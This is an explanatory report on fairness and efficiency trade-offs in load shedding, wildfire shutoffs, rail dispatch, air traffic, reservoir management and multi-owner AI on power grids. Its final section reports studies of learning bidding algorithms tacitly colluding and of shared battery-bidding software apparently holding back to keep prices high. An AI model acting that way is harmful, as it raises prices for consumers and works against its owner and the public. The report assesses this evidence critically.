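Fairness rules add constraints, and more constraints take longer to solve. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, want plans within milliseconds, because a delay can let a failure spread. Their model has four protections:

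- no bus may lose more than 40% of its demand;
- no bus may lose more than a set multiple of the average share;
- the shares at any two buses may differ only by a set amount;
- cuts may not fall too heavily on areas that score high on any of five characteristics, including disability, minority status and housing type.

The limit based on the average has the weakness already described, that raising everyone's cut relaxes it, but the 40% ceiling doesn't. The researchers intend the fourth rule to make cuts independent of the five characteristics, but it limits a sum of cuts multiplied by scores. Since neither cuts nor scores can be negative, the easiest way to keep that sum low is to cut areas with low scores, so in practice the rule protects areas with high scores.

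Their shortcut works because, in any given shortage, only the limits that the best plan reaches affect it. For example, a line's capacity limit has no effect if the plan loads the line to only 60%. A neural network learns to predict from the demand at each bus which limits the plan will reach, and the program can then solve a set of linear equations instead of the optimisation.

On a 73-bus grid, the equations were roughly 20,000 times faster than the ordinary optimisation, taking 0.0003 seconds instead of about 6. The network was right 99.46% of the time about the limits that changed from case to case. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers varied demand at only two of the 73 buses and only six limits changed. If the network misses a limit, the plan may overload a line or break a fairness rule, so operators would want to check each plan before using it.

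This speed is valuable for automatic protection against a collapse. It would have made little difference in New Orleans, where the utilities had 30 minutes, enough time for a 6-second calculation.

### Wildfire shutoffs weighted by vulnerability

Operators usually have more time when they switch lines off to prevent fires, and several researchers have studied giving priority to vulnerable neighbourhoods during these shutoffs. Many use the Social Vulnerability Index from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ranks census tracts (small statistical areas) on 16 factors such as income, disability, language and housing.

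*Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (Taylor, Setyawan and colleagues, 2023) compares three quantities a utility might minimise: the power it cuts, the vulnerability of the people it cuts off, and the product of the two. It tests them on a grid of six blocks, with random vulnerability scores from 0 to 10, at different levels of fire risk that the utility would accept. A block ranks higher the more often it keeps its supply. The sixth block, which contains the substation, always stays on.

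| Block | Demand | Vulnerability score | Rank by power | Rank by vulnerability | Rank by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,013 kW | 4 | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| 6 | 200 kW | 3 | 2nd | 5th | 4th |
| 5 | 25 kW | 6 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| 2 | 185 kW | 9 | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| 3 | 0 kW | 2 | 5th | 4th | 5th |

Minimising the power cut ranks the most vulnerable block fourth for supply. Multiplying each block's demand by its vulnerability score moves that block up to second, but still favours heavy users. A home that uses 4 kW and scores 3 outranks a home that uses 1 kW and scores 9. Ranking by vulnerability alone avoids this, but can put a block with almost no demand ahead of one with a thousand homes.

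Taylor and colleagues also tested the combined measure on a synthetic grid for part of the San Francisco Bay Area, using real fire and vulnerability data. The plan halved the fire risk and still served 99.6% of demand. The grid's many solar panels and batteries let separate sections run as small grids, so there was little shortage to share. The researchers did not test the other two measures on this grid, so the effect of the vulnerability weights there is unknown.

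The same index can have the opposite effect if a designer puts it elsewhere in the model. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the fire risk of each line that stays on. If two lines are equally likely to start a fire, the one that crosses more vulnerable tracts uses up more of the permitted risk, so the program is more likely to switch it off. This protects the residents from fire but makes them more likely to lose power. Taylor and colleagues weight the outage instead and assume that every community is equally vulnerable to fire. A utility that announces "priority for vulnerable communities" therefore has to explain whether it means protecting them from fire or from losing power.

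Over a season of shutoffs, the same communities may also lose power repeatedly. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, simulated the 2021 fire season on a grid in the southwestern United States to compare ways of sharing the burden. They note that many combinations of lines may reduce the fire risk by about the same amount while cutting off different communities. In those cases, a utility can rotate shutoffs among communities with little effect on fire risk.

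### What an area average hides

Priority by area can also miss the people it is meant to protect. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, using a synthetic grid that covers much of Texas and five days of high fire risk in June 2021. A planner has $1 billion to bury power lines, at $7 million a mile, and switches off the most dangerous lines that remain above ground. If no lines are buried, 1.22% of the whole population's electricity demand goes unmet, compared with 2.52% for Indigenous residents.

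The researchers then added rules modelled on Justice40, a Biden administration initiative to direct 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. They used either the Social Vulnerability Index or CEJST, a federal screening tool, to identify those communities. They also tried a min-max rule, which minimises the largest percentage cut for any demographic group.

| How the planner spends $1 billion | Demand cut, everyone | Demand cut, Indigenous residents |
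|---|---|---|
| Smallest total cut | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of the money to CEJST areas | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of the improvement to CEJST areas | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| 40% of the money to areas the vulnerability index picks | 0.37% | 1.18% |
| 40% of the improvement to areas the vulnerability index picks | 0.37% | 0.88% |
| Min-max across groups | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| Min-max, plus 40% of the improvement to areas the vulnerability index picks | 0.45% | 0.75% |

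Three of the four area rules left Indigenous residents worse off than a plan with no fairness rule, and the fourth helped them only slightly. All four increased the total amount of power cut. Pollack and colleagues think the rules probably moved money to places where burying lines is expensive or few people live, so the planner could bury fewer of the lines that mattered.

The researchers call the underlying problem the curse of aggregation. Even in the tracts with the largest Indigenous populations, Indigenous people make up less than 5% of residents, so the tract's average mostly describes their neighbours. Some tracts in the top few per cent of the state for both fire risk and Indigenous population did not count as vulnerable on either measure. A version of CEJST that the researchers adapted to wildfire in Texas did not solve the problem either.

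The min-max rule worked better because it tracks each group directly. It lowered the Indigenous cut by about a fifth but raised the overall cut by at least a quarter, from 0.33% to between 0.41% and 0.53%, depending on the area rule used with it. Part of that increase was avoidable, since the plans in the last two rows do equally well for the worst-off group. The rule also needs a list of groups, and an average can still hide cuts to anyone not listed. The study assumes that an outage affects all groups at a bus in proportion to their numbers.

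The choice of area also matters. *Social vulnerability of the people exposed to wildfires* finds that Californians exposed to fires were less vulnerable than the state's overall population, largely because many of the most vulnerable people live in big cities. The study's index gives every resident of a census tract the same score, so a patient who depends on a ventilator in a prosperous suburb counts as having low vulnerability. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, a study of shutoffs in California, lists the loss of power to home medical equipment among the likely reasons outages increase deaths and healthcare use. A utility would do better to keep a register of such patients than to infer their needs from their tract.

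Hospitals need separate treatment too. None of the fairness indices would stop a plan from blacking one out, and an equal cut of 16% could be disastrous for a hospital that has no working generator. Zhou and colleagues allow a lower ceiling on the cut at any bus with critical loads. This is sensible, but it also protects everyone who shares the hospital's circuit. The other circuits must then make up the difference, so neighbourhoods far from a hospital may lose power more often for reasons that have nothing to do with their needs. Legal priority lists, which a later section covers, can have the same effect.

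### Who lost power in real outages

The best evidence on who loses power comes from Texas in February 2021, when extreme cold left the state short of generation and operators imposed rolling blackouts. In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) found that low-income and minority groups in Harris County, which includes Houston, had significantly more extensive and longer outages. Pollack and colleagues cite later work on the same storm which also found that minority areas lost more power, at every level of income, but that income itself mattered less.

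These patterns in who lost power do not show that anyone chose the areas because of who lived there. Exempt circuits, the layout of the network and storm damage could all produce them. Still, the storm caused a shortage of generation, and the 14-bus study found little downside to spreading the cut in that kind of emergency.

Mistakes in carrying out a cut can matter far more than the extra load shed to make cuts fairer. During the same cold spell, MISO required 26 MW of load shedding from New Orleans, but the local utility cut 105 MW, according to New Orleans City Council's *Entergy New Orleans notifies council*. The council's president said the city had borne an excessive share of the statewide blackout. The 79 MW cut unnecessarily is about as much as the entire shortage in the 14-bus simulation, where making the cuts nearly equal added 1.03 MW of load shedding.

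Less evidence is available on the New Orleans outage of May 2025. Axios reports that Entergy's operators used models to select the neighbourhoods, and Bayham's resolution names places from the Garden District to Treme. In its own review, Entergy (2025) credits employees with preventing further load shedding and cascading outages. Customer counts by parish cannot show whether poorer or sicker residents lost more than others. To find out, an auditor would need to know which circuits the operators switched off, for how long, and who lives in the homes they supply.

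## Where do the goals conflict in railways, air traffic and water supply?

When power is short, a grid operator decides whose supply to cut. Railway dispatchers, air traffic managers and dam operators make similar choices when track, airspace or water runs short. A dispatcher may have only minutes to decide, while a dam operator may have a month. Researchers have also set out quite different goals for each role.

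### Which train waits?

In an invented example, a signal fault leaves an express and a freight train waiting for the same stretch of single track. The express carries 300 passengers, 40 of whom must change to an hourly local train with 100 people already on board. If the freight train goes first, the express arrives 9 minutes late and the 40 miss their connection, unless the dispatcher holds the local train for 5 minutes. If the express goes first, it arrives on time, but the heavy freight train restarts slowly and arrives 12 minutes late.

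| Choice | Delay to trains | Delay to passengers | Energy to restart the stopped train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight first | 9 minutes | 4,740 passenger-minutes | 46 kWh |
| Freight first, local train held | 14 minutes | 3,040 passenger-minutes | 46 kWh |
| Express first | 12 minutes | 0 | 174 kWh |

The choice with the least train delay is the worst for passengers, mostly because 40 people wait an hour. Letting the express go first spares all 40 that wait, but it is worse for the freight customer and raises the electricity bill.

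*An Efficient MaxSAT-DDD Approach for Train Rescheduling* (2026) gives a typical mathematical form of the problem. Safe separation between trains is a constraint. If train i reaches its destination at time tᵢ and the timetable has it arriving at aᵢ, its delay is

δᵢ = max(0, tᵢ − aᵢ)

and the software minimises the sum of the costs cᵢ(δᵢ). A railway could give the express a steeper cost than the freight train. But a missed connection depends on two trains at once, since the 40 passengers are fine if the local train is late too. A sum of separate costs for each train cannot express this, so the designer has to add a term for the pair.

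*Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition* (2025) measures passenger delay by multiplying each departure's delay by the number of passengers boarding, then adding the wait for those who could not get on and have to take the next train. The model weighs this delay against operating costs, because a longer train leaves fewer people behind but uses more energy. Someone has to decide how much extra energy use is justified to save passengers a given amount of time.

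### What Flatland rewards

Much of the research on learning systems for railways uses the Flatland simulator. The Swiss railway SBB runs more than 10,000 trains a day over more than 13,000 switches, and expects to need about 30% more capacity. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) explains that testing new ideas in SBB's detailed physical simulator is too slow. Flatland replaces it with a grid of cells, each with room for one train.

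In the original version, a train lost points for every time step until it reached its destination, and all trains could share a bonus once they had all arrived. This reward measured journey time rather than punctuality, so a train gained as much by arriving 20 steps early as by avoiding 20 steps of delay.

Later versions have timetables with intermediate stops, and the penalty settings affect whether a train does better to skip a stop or arrive late. In the default settings in the Flatland Association's *flatland.envs.rewards module*, the penalty is 1 point for missing a stop and 0.2 points for each step of lateness. A train that would be six steps late therefore does better to skip the stop, other things being equal. The Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, the rules for a 2026 competition, raise the two penalties to 50 and 0.5, so skipping a stop is better only if the train would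 be more than 100 steps late.

The competition also deducts 1 point per step of delay at the destination, at least 100 for failing to arrive, and 250 for a collision, although the simulator stops the train before it crashes. The scoring caps each train's total penalty at the number of steps in the episode. In a 200-step episode, one collision takes a train to the cap, so missing its remaining stops adds no penalty. None of the penalties concerns connections, passenger numbers, freight or energy. If each step represented one minute, Flatland's delay penalty would favour letting the freight train go first.

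Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, trained two policies in the railway simulator Flatland as part of the AI4REALNET project. One sets when each train departs, and the other sets its route. The researchers tested them 50 times on each of five levels, with 7 to 80 trains and random breakdowns lasting 20 to 50 steps. In the 80-train scenario, about half the trains reached their destinations, more than with any of the four rival methods. On average, no more than four trains blocked each other permanently. Most of the others probably never set out, because the departure policy held them back until too little time remained.

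Castagna and colleagues prioritized arrivals and avoiding gridlock over reducing total delay, and average delay grew with traffic. Every train ran at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with about 46 when speeds varied. The test may therefore understate the arrival rate, and it doesn't show how the system would handle slow freight trains among fast expresses. The departure policy receives data on how much a train's route overlaps with others, but not on how many people are aboard, so it could hold back a full commuter train on a busy line while a nearly empty one leaves from a quiet station.

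Dispatchers already have some software support. SBB's Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, and the German railway has an automatic dispatching assistant, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite as an effort to improve the quality and speed of routing. Even with better routing, someone still has to decide which train should wait. In the example, an assistant that ranked its options by total train delay would put holding the local train last, although holding it would spare 40 people an hour's wait.

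### How is delay shared when an airport loses capacity?

In an invented example, four flights are due at an airport at 18:00, two from airline A and two from airline B. A storm limits landings to one every five minutes, so the flights land 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes late. Each minute of delay costs B €40 per flight and A €100 per flight, because A's aircraft are full of connecting passengers.

| Allocation | A's delay | B's delay | Total delay | Total cost |
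|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | €1,500 |
| Nearly equal costs | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | €1,800 |
| Equal delay | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | €2,100 |

Equal delay costs €600 more than the cheapest allocation, so its price of fairness is 600/1,500, or 40%. The allocation with nearly equal costs has a price of fairness of 20%. If efficiency is measured by total minutes of delay, the price is zero, because every order adds up to 30 minutes. A lexicographic model that minimised total delay first and inequality second would therefore select equal delay, with a price of fairness of zero. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) describes recent lexicographic models and others that weigh two objectives against each other, covering fairness between airlines, onward connections and noise.

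A percentage loss of efficiency is hard to interpret without knowing how efficiency was measured. Fang and colleagues found a 1.27% loss in their 14-bus study, where they measured efficiency essentially by the amount of power cut. A comparable figure for an airport would require each airline's true costs, which a traffic manager doesn't know.

The meaning of "fair" is just as unsettled. *Delay Mitigation in Air Traffic Flow Management* (2020) criticises several studies for treating equal delay as fair without defining fairness. Giving each airline the same total delay makes some sense when each has two flights, but it would be absurd if one airline had ten flights and the other had one.

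*An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) quotes earlier research according to which most proposals for drastically cutting airlines' delay costs were never put into practice, ostensibly because of fairness. In *A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, Vazirani (2011) proposes letting airlines pay to reduce the delay of particular flights, on the grounds that they are the best judges of what a delay costs them. Airlines that pay more wait less, and the question of fairness is, in Vazirani's words, "simply finessed away".

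Suppose the authority charges €900 for landing on time, €400 for landing 5 minutes late, €200 for 10 minutes and nothing for 15. At these prices, none of the four flights would gain by switching slots, and A takes the first two slots.

| | A's total cost | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal delay, no charges | €1,500 | €600 |
| Market | €1,800 | €1,200 |
| Market, with the charges returned equally | €1,050 | €450 |

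The market produces the cheapest allocation of delay, but both airlines end up worse off than with equal delay because the authority collects €1,500. If the authority refunds half of that to each airline, both are better off. The airlines would then presumably disagree about how to divide the refund rather than the delay.

Airlines also start from unequal positions. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) explains that the usual rules for long-term airport slots let an airline keep a slot indefinitely if it uses it enough, which makes it hard for new airlines to get in. A storm-day rule that kept flights in their scheduled order would preserve the established airlines' advantage.

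### Controllers' workload

Airspace capacity depends mainly on how much traffic the controllers can monitor, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. Managers can protect controllers by limiting the number of flights that enter a sector each hour, but a lower limit means more delay. Suppose 44 flights an hour are due to enter for two hours, followed by 30 an hour. With a limit of 40, a queue of 8 flights builds up over the two hours and takes another 48 minutes to clear. The total delay is 672 minutes. With a limit of 42, the queue reaches only 4 flights and the total delay is 280 minutes.

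Raising the limit by 5% thus cuts the delay by 58%. Airlines will notice the shorter delay at once, but the extra strain on a controller may not appear in any statistic until something goes wrong. Software cannot show this trade-off if it treats the limit as fixed, and it would often recommend exceeding the limit if it weighed workload against delay.

Managers can also relieve the pressure by assigning more controllers or using neighbouring sectors. They can start planning these measures up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time to check what the software recommends, though checking may still be hard. *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality* (2025) points out that managers think in hourly rates and counts, while most optimisation models assign a delay to each flight. A manager can judge from experience whether 42 flights an hour is too many for a sector, but would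 find it harder to judge whether 300 separate delays make sense.

### How much water should a dam release?

Irrigation conflicts with preventing floods on the lake shore, and Hayes and colleagues also list hydropower, navigation and preventing floods further downstream among the goals of a reservoir. On the Nile, different countries have different goals. Ethiopia built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam for electricity, and Egypt fears that it will reduce the flow to its own High Aswan Dam.

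*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) simulates 20 years of operating four dams on the Nile. Each month, the software uses the reservoir levels to set the percentage of water released from each reservoir. It has four objectives: reduce unmet irrigation demand in Egypt, reduce it in Sudan, keep the water at Aswan high enough to generate power, and increase hydropower in Ethiopia.

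The method that did best, evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search, is a standard one in water management. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) describes each policy as a formula with adjustable parameters that uses the state of the reservoirs to set how much water to release. An evolutionary search, like the one tested on the Dutch grid, varies the parameters instead of the individual decisions, and the surviving settings approximate the Pareto front.

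On the Nile, this search returned 327 alternatives. The best of three reinforcement-learning methods returned 41 and reached 68% of the search's hypervolume (the range of outcomes its alternatives dominate), while the other two reached 10% and 1%. But the search probably had far more simulated experience. If each of its 20,000 evaluations covered the full 20 years, it simulated 4.8 million monthly steps, compared with 200,000 for each learning method. Osika and colleagues chose these amounts by watching when results levelled off, so longer training might not have helped much.

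A chart shows the alternatives, with one vertical axis per objective. Each policy is a line across the four axes. Higher is better, so a policy without trade-offs would run flat along the top. Where a line drops steeply between two axes, a negotiator can see which country loses when another gains. But the chart has no axis for floods or river ecology, even though Sudan now accepts that the Ethiopian dam could help to control floods. It also measures hydropower as energy generated and leaves out what that energy would sell for.

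*MARLIN* (2025) describes a reservoir controller with separate objectives for safety, supply, efficiency and ecology, which includes a minimum river flow. The safety objective adds up the time steps in which each reservoir is above its safe level, with larger weights for populated areas. At a given reservoir, a time step counts the same whether the water is one centimetre or two metres too high. The reward for the simulated dam in *Gym4ReaL* (2025) covers meeting daily demand, avoiding overflow and preventing later shortages, but not protecting the river downstream.

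### What happened when people used the alternatives

In *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers* (2019), Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling watched nine managers from six utilities work with such charts at a 2016 workshop. The managers played engineers choosing a long-term plan for an imaginary utility, so the study concerns new reservoirs and water rights rather than daily releases. The search had produced about 1,000 plans for each climate scenario, and the researchers picked 20 of them by hand for each exercise.

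With two objectives on the chart, five managers weighted both equally, two looked for the point where a further gain in one was no longer worth the loss in the other, and two put one objective first. As the researchers added objectives, the managers often changed their choices, and their choices diverged further. All nine were acting for the same utility with the same data, so conflicting interests cannot explain the disagreement. More information about trade-offs apparently increased it, though a role-play with nine people is limited evidence.

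The Colorado River provided a much larger trial, with real interests at stake. The Bureau of Reclamation runs Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead, and the rules for operating them expire at the end of 2026. From December 2023 to March 2026, the Bureau offered a public website where anyone could design an operating strategy and compare its trade-offs with those of others. The site could test strategies under more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions, according to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*. A RiverWare presentation (2023) describes the method behind the process, which included an evolutionary search like the one used on the Nile.

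The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) reports that users entered more than 500 strategies, which helped the agency draw up its alternatives. But the seven states never agreed on one. They disagreed over who should use less water, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Feds’ plan for Colorado River tries to keep Powell and Mead infrastructure* (2026). The downstream states had already taken large cuts and wanted a firmer commitment from the upstream states, which replied that they could not save water they didn't have.

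On 21 August 2026, the federal government, acting alone, adopted a ten-year framework and rules for 2027 and 2028, which the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) summarises. The rules cut the downstream states' combined use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, or 16.7%.

| State | Normal allocation (million acre-feet) | Allocation for 2027 and 2028 | Cut |
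|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.80 | 2.04 | 27.1% |
| California | 4.40 | 3.96 | 10.0% |
| Nevada | 0.30 | 0.25 | 16.7% |

Nevada's percentage is the same as it would have been under an equal-shares rule, but Nevada sued three days later. It argued, among other things, that the government had misapplied the law of the river and considered too narrow a range of alternatives. The upstream states have only a voluntary target of up to 200,000 acre-feet.

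The states had years to study the trade-offs with good tools, and they still disagreed. This doesn't show that the website failed, because nobody knows how the talks would have gone without it, and they took place in a severe drought. By July 2026 the two lakes together held less water than at any time since 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026).

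### Limits, prices and time

| | Railways | Air traffic | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | safe distance between trains | flights per hour in a sector | minimum level of Lake Powell |
| Goals traded against each other | delay, missed stops, sometimes energy | delay, cost, equity between airlines | irrigation, hydropower, sometimes floods |
| Missing from a model above | connections, freight and energy in Flatland | controllers' strain below the limit | floods and ecology on the Nile |
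| Time to decide | minutes | up to a week for planning, seconds in flight | a month in the Nile model |

Lake Powell's limit indirectly protects another goal, power generation. The new rules aim to keep the lake at 3,510 feet or higher, 20 feet above the level at which the dam can no longer generate power. Safety is less secure in the learning systems. Flatland penalizes collisions and *MARLIN* penalizes dangerous water levels, so in both cases a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the danger, as with the penalty for an overloaded power line.

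The time available mainly affects who makes the trade-off. Governments had time to negotiate the division of the Colorado River's water in detail. A dispatcher with two trains waiting at a red signal cannot consult the freight company or count the passengers who will miss their connection, so the railway has to decide beforehand how long a local train may wait for a late express and whether a full passenger train may overtake a freight train.

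## If each operator's AI serves its owner, does the whole network benefit?

Many companies use the same grid, and each can buy its own AI system. A system may do exactly what its owner wants while the network as a whole does worse. This is the same gap between an owner's interest and the interest of everyone affected that arises with a single owner, but with many owners acting at once.

### The price of anarchy

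Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each own a battery on the same local grid. Charging slowly at midday earns a company €300 a day. Charging fast earns an extra €300 a day but strains a line, and the grid company then spends €400 a day on redispatch for each battery that charges fast. The two battery owners split that bill equally through their network charges.

| | Company 2 charges slowly | Company 2 charges fast |
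|---|---|---|
| Company 1 charges slowly | €300 each | €100 for company 1, €400 for company 2 |
| Company 1 charges fast | €400 for company 1, €100 for company 2 | €200 each |

Each company earns €100 more by charging fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore charge fast and earn €200 each, although each would earn €300 if both charged slowly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

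The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 600/400, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest does not reduce the group's total. Better software would not lower the ratio, because any system that serves its owner well will choose fast charging.

When each home battery serves its owner, customers can receive far less energy than under the best joint plan. In *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games*, Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2025) studied home batteries that trade automatically at prices announced in advance. They measured how much energy reaches customers, including surplus that the batteries save for later. They compared the best plan with the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which no household can earn more by changing only its own battery's behavior. With two periods and a rising price,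 the best plan delivers at most twice as much energy as the worst equilibrium. If the price never changes, a household earns nothing by storing energy, so leaving every battery idle is an equilibrium however much surplus is wasted, and the ratio has no upper limit.

Cooperation helps only if enough households take part. With 24 periods, the ratio has no upper limit when groups of up to 22 households can coordinate, whatever the prices. If groups of 23 can coordinate, the ratio is at most 24, which is still a very weak guarantee.

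Krogmann and colleagues deliberately simplify the grid and assume that batteries do not affect prices. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) suggests that the price assumption makes batteries look too much alike. In its simulation, the average correlation between two batteries' hourly behaviour fell from 0.88 to 0.54 when batteries could affect prices. Charging in a cheap hour raises that hour's price, so households gain less from trading and rely more on storing their own solar power, which varies from home to home.

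### RAND's simulated grid

What happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI? Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated this with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators decide how much demand to serve. The score for the whole grid is

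aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

where λ is a large number that penalises any mismatch between supply and demand. The paper's own formula gives the costs the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint, since it would turn them into gains.

At each step, some players lose their connection and the program picks one player at random. If that player is connected, it chooses a new action a with probability

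P(a) = e^(T × u(a)) / (sum of e^(T × u) over all the actions it considers)

Here u is the player's payoff, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. This extends the earlier formula for a teacher's comparisons to more than two options, so actions with much lower payoffs are unlikely but still possible.

In the main experiment, AI players consider every possible action, while other players consider only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

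| AI players | What happened | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One generator and one aggregator | slow, steady rise | about −15,000 |
| Three of each | faster rise, fairly stable | about −16,000 |
| Six, ten or twelve of each | fast rise, but more runs later fell as numbers grew | near 0, or about −4.5 million after a fall |
| AI players limited to nearby actions | fast rise to a stable level | about −970,000 |

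The paper prints the scores in an ambiguous form, such as "-4.5x10e6". If that means -45 million rather than -4.5 million, every score in the last column is ten times as large, but the ratios are the same. The number of adopters in the second row is also uncertain, because one sentence gives six of each but the description of the graphs gives three. Three is probably right, since runs with six of each were already less stable.

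The falls began with rare bad choices. An AI player that considers every action can suddenly produce far too much or too little power. The next player may be unable to correct this because it is the wrong type, has too little room to adjust, or also makes a mistake. Players limited to nearby actions make only small mistakes, so they kept the grid steady while there were many of them. In the replication of the original model, no run recovered after settling at the lower level.

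Unlike in the two-battery problem, each player's payoff here includes the whole penalty for mismatch, so any change that helps the player raises the grid's score by the same amount. The players' interests therefore don't conflict, but they can still get stuck with a loss that no single player can fix. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the loss may be the price of anarchy, or may result from their starting conditions and settings. The ratio of scores used in the battery example would not be meaningful here because the best score is close to zero.

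The result depends heavily on how the simulation represents AI. The AI players have more options but no better judgement, so they are bound to make some large mistakes. Other experiments changed one ability at a time, so that AI players chose the best action more reliably, acted more often or lost their connection half as often, and those runs settled at a stable level. None of the experiments combined a full range of options with better judgement, which a company buying such a system would expect.

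The replication is also incomplete. The model comes from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, who found a stable level far below zero. Tapia and colleagues found a similar level, but also the high one near zero, which does not appear in the original results. This discrepancy matters because the fall from the high level to the low one is their main finding. Tapia and colleagues also tested only one algorithm, on a grid where lines cannot overload and failures cannot cascade. The simulation shows how widespread adoption could cause trouble, but does little to show how likely that is on a real grid.

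### Do bidding algorithms keep prices high?

The two battery companies lost money because they failed to cooperate. But sellers in an electricity market can also cooperate at their customers' expense. This would count as an improvement if the price of anarchy were calculated from sellers' profits alone, so the total has to include customers' gains and losses.

Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, found that simple learning algorithms could do this in a simulated market. When one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it with low prices, then gradually raised them again. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, saw seemingly collusive behaviour among algorithms that ran batteries using only past prices and their own payoffs.

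Later work disputes whether this is collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) offers evidence that the algorithms may have explored too few alternatives. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices become permanent once algorithms stop experimenting. The explanation matters for policy because better algorithms may lower prices if the cause is too little exploration, but they might punish price cuts more effectively if such punishment is what keeps prices high.

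Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate collusion from other causes of high prices. They trained four generators to bid on a simulated seven-bus grid, in 18 settings with different demand, costs and line limits. Prices were usually modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. When a line is full, the generators behind it face less competition, so they can charge more without coordinating.

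Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then ran three tests on three of the settings with line limits:

- They forced one generator to pursue the highest immediate profit. In two settings, competitors lowered their bids, which reduced its profit, and later returned to their earlier bids.
- They retrained the agents with very little memory or concern for future profit. The punishment disappeared in those two settings, but normal bids did not consistently fall.
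- They let the generators take turns pursuing immediate profit. In the same two settings, this paid at first but generally left them worse off than before.

The third setting showed no sign of collusion despite its high prices. Even in the other two, line limits explain part of the high prices, since bids stayed high after the punishment disappeared. The design also made coordination easier than it would be in practice. Demand and costs stayed constant during each run, and the part of the training program that evaluated each agent's bids could use information about the whole market, which rival companies training their systems separately would not have.

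*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied the bids of 52 large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, handle about two thirds of the capacity whose software provider Eschenbaum could identify.

Eschenbaum reran the market calculation with a battery offering more power at a lower price, then compared the profits. Suppose this offer would earn the battery's owner $100 but cost rivals with the same software $150 by lowering the market price. Software that served only its owner would make the offer. Holding back makes sense only if the software gives rivals' losses at least two thirds (100/150) as much weight as the owner's gains.

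During the evening peak, the estimated weight on rivals' profits was close to 1 when a provider handled roughly 30 to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30%, there was no sign that rivals' profits carried any weight. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year. If the interpretation is right, each time the software holds a battery back, it works against the interests of the battery's owner as well as the public, although the owner may gain when rivals' batteries hold back in turn.

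As a check, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with other providers, matched by number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the batteries that shared software. The evidence is stronger for Tesla than for Fluence. An unrecorded cost of $8 to $28 per megawatt-hour could explain the restraint of the Fluence batteries, and Eschenbaum's cost estimates can vary by $11, which is more than the lower end of that range. For Tesla, the unrecorded cost would have to be at least $16, and in some cases no cost would be enough. Eschenbaum inferred the software's priorities from its bids, so the study cannot establish whether anyone designed the software this way.

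In its *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026), the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) found no sustained market power across the market, but noted that automation and battery bidding make companies' conduct harder to assess. The AER's finding is compatible with Eschenbaum's, because the effect Eschenbaum found arises only in certain regions and evening hours.

### Charges, limits and coordination

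The grid company could solve the problem for the two batteries by billing each owner for the full €400 in redispatch costs that its battery causes. Fast charging would then earn €200 and slow charging €300, whatever the other company did, so both would charge slowly and the price of anarchy would be 1. On a real grid, it is harder to work out who caused an overload. Fees also don't eliminate mistakes, which players in RAND's simulation made even though they faced the full penalty.

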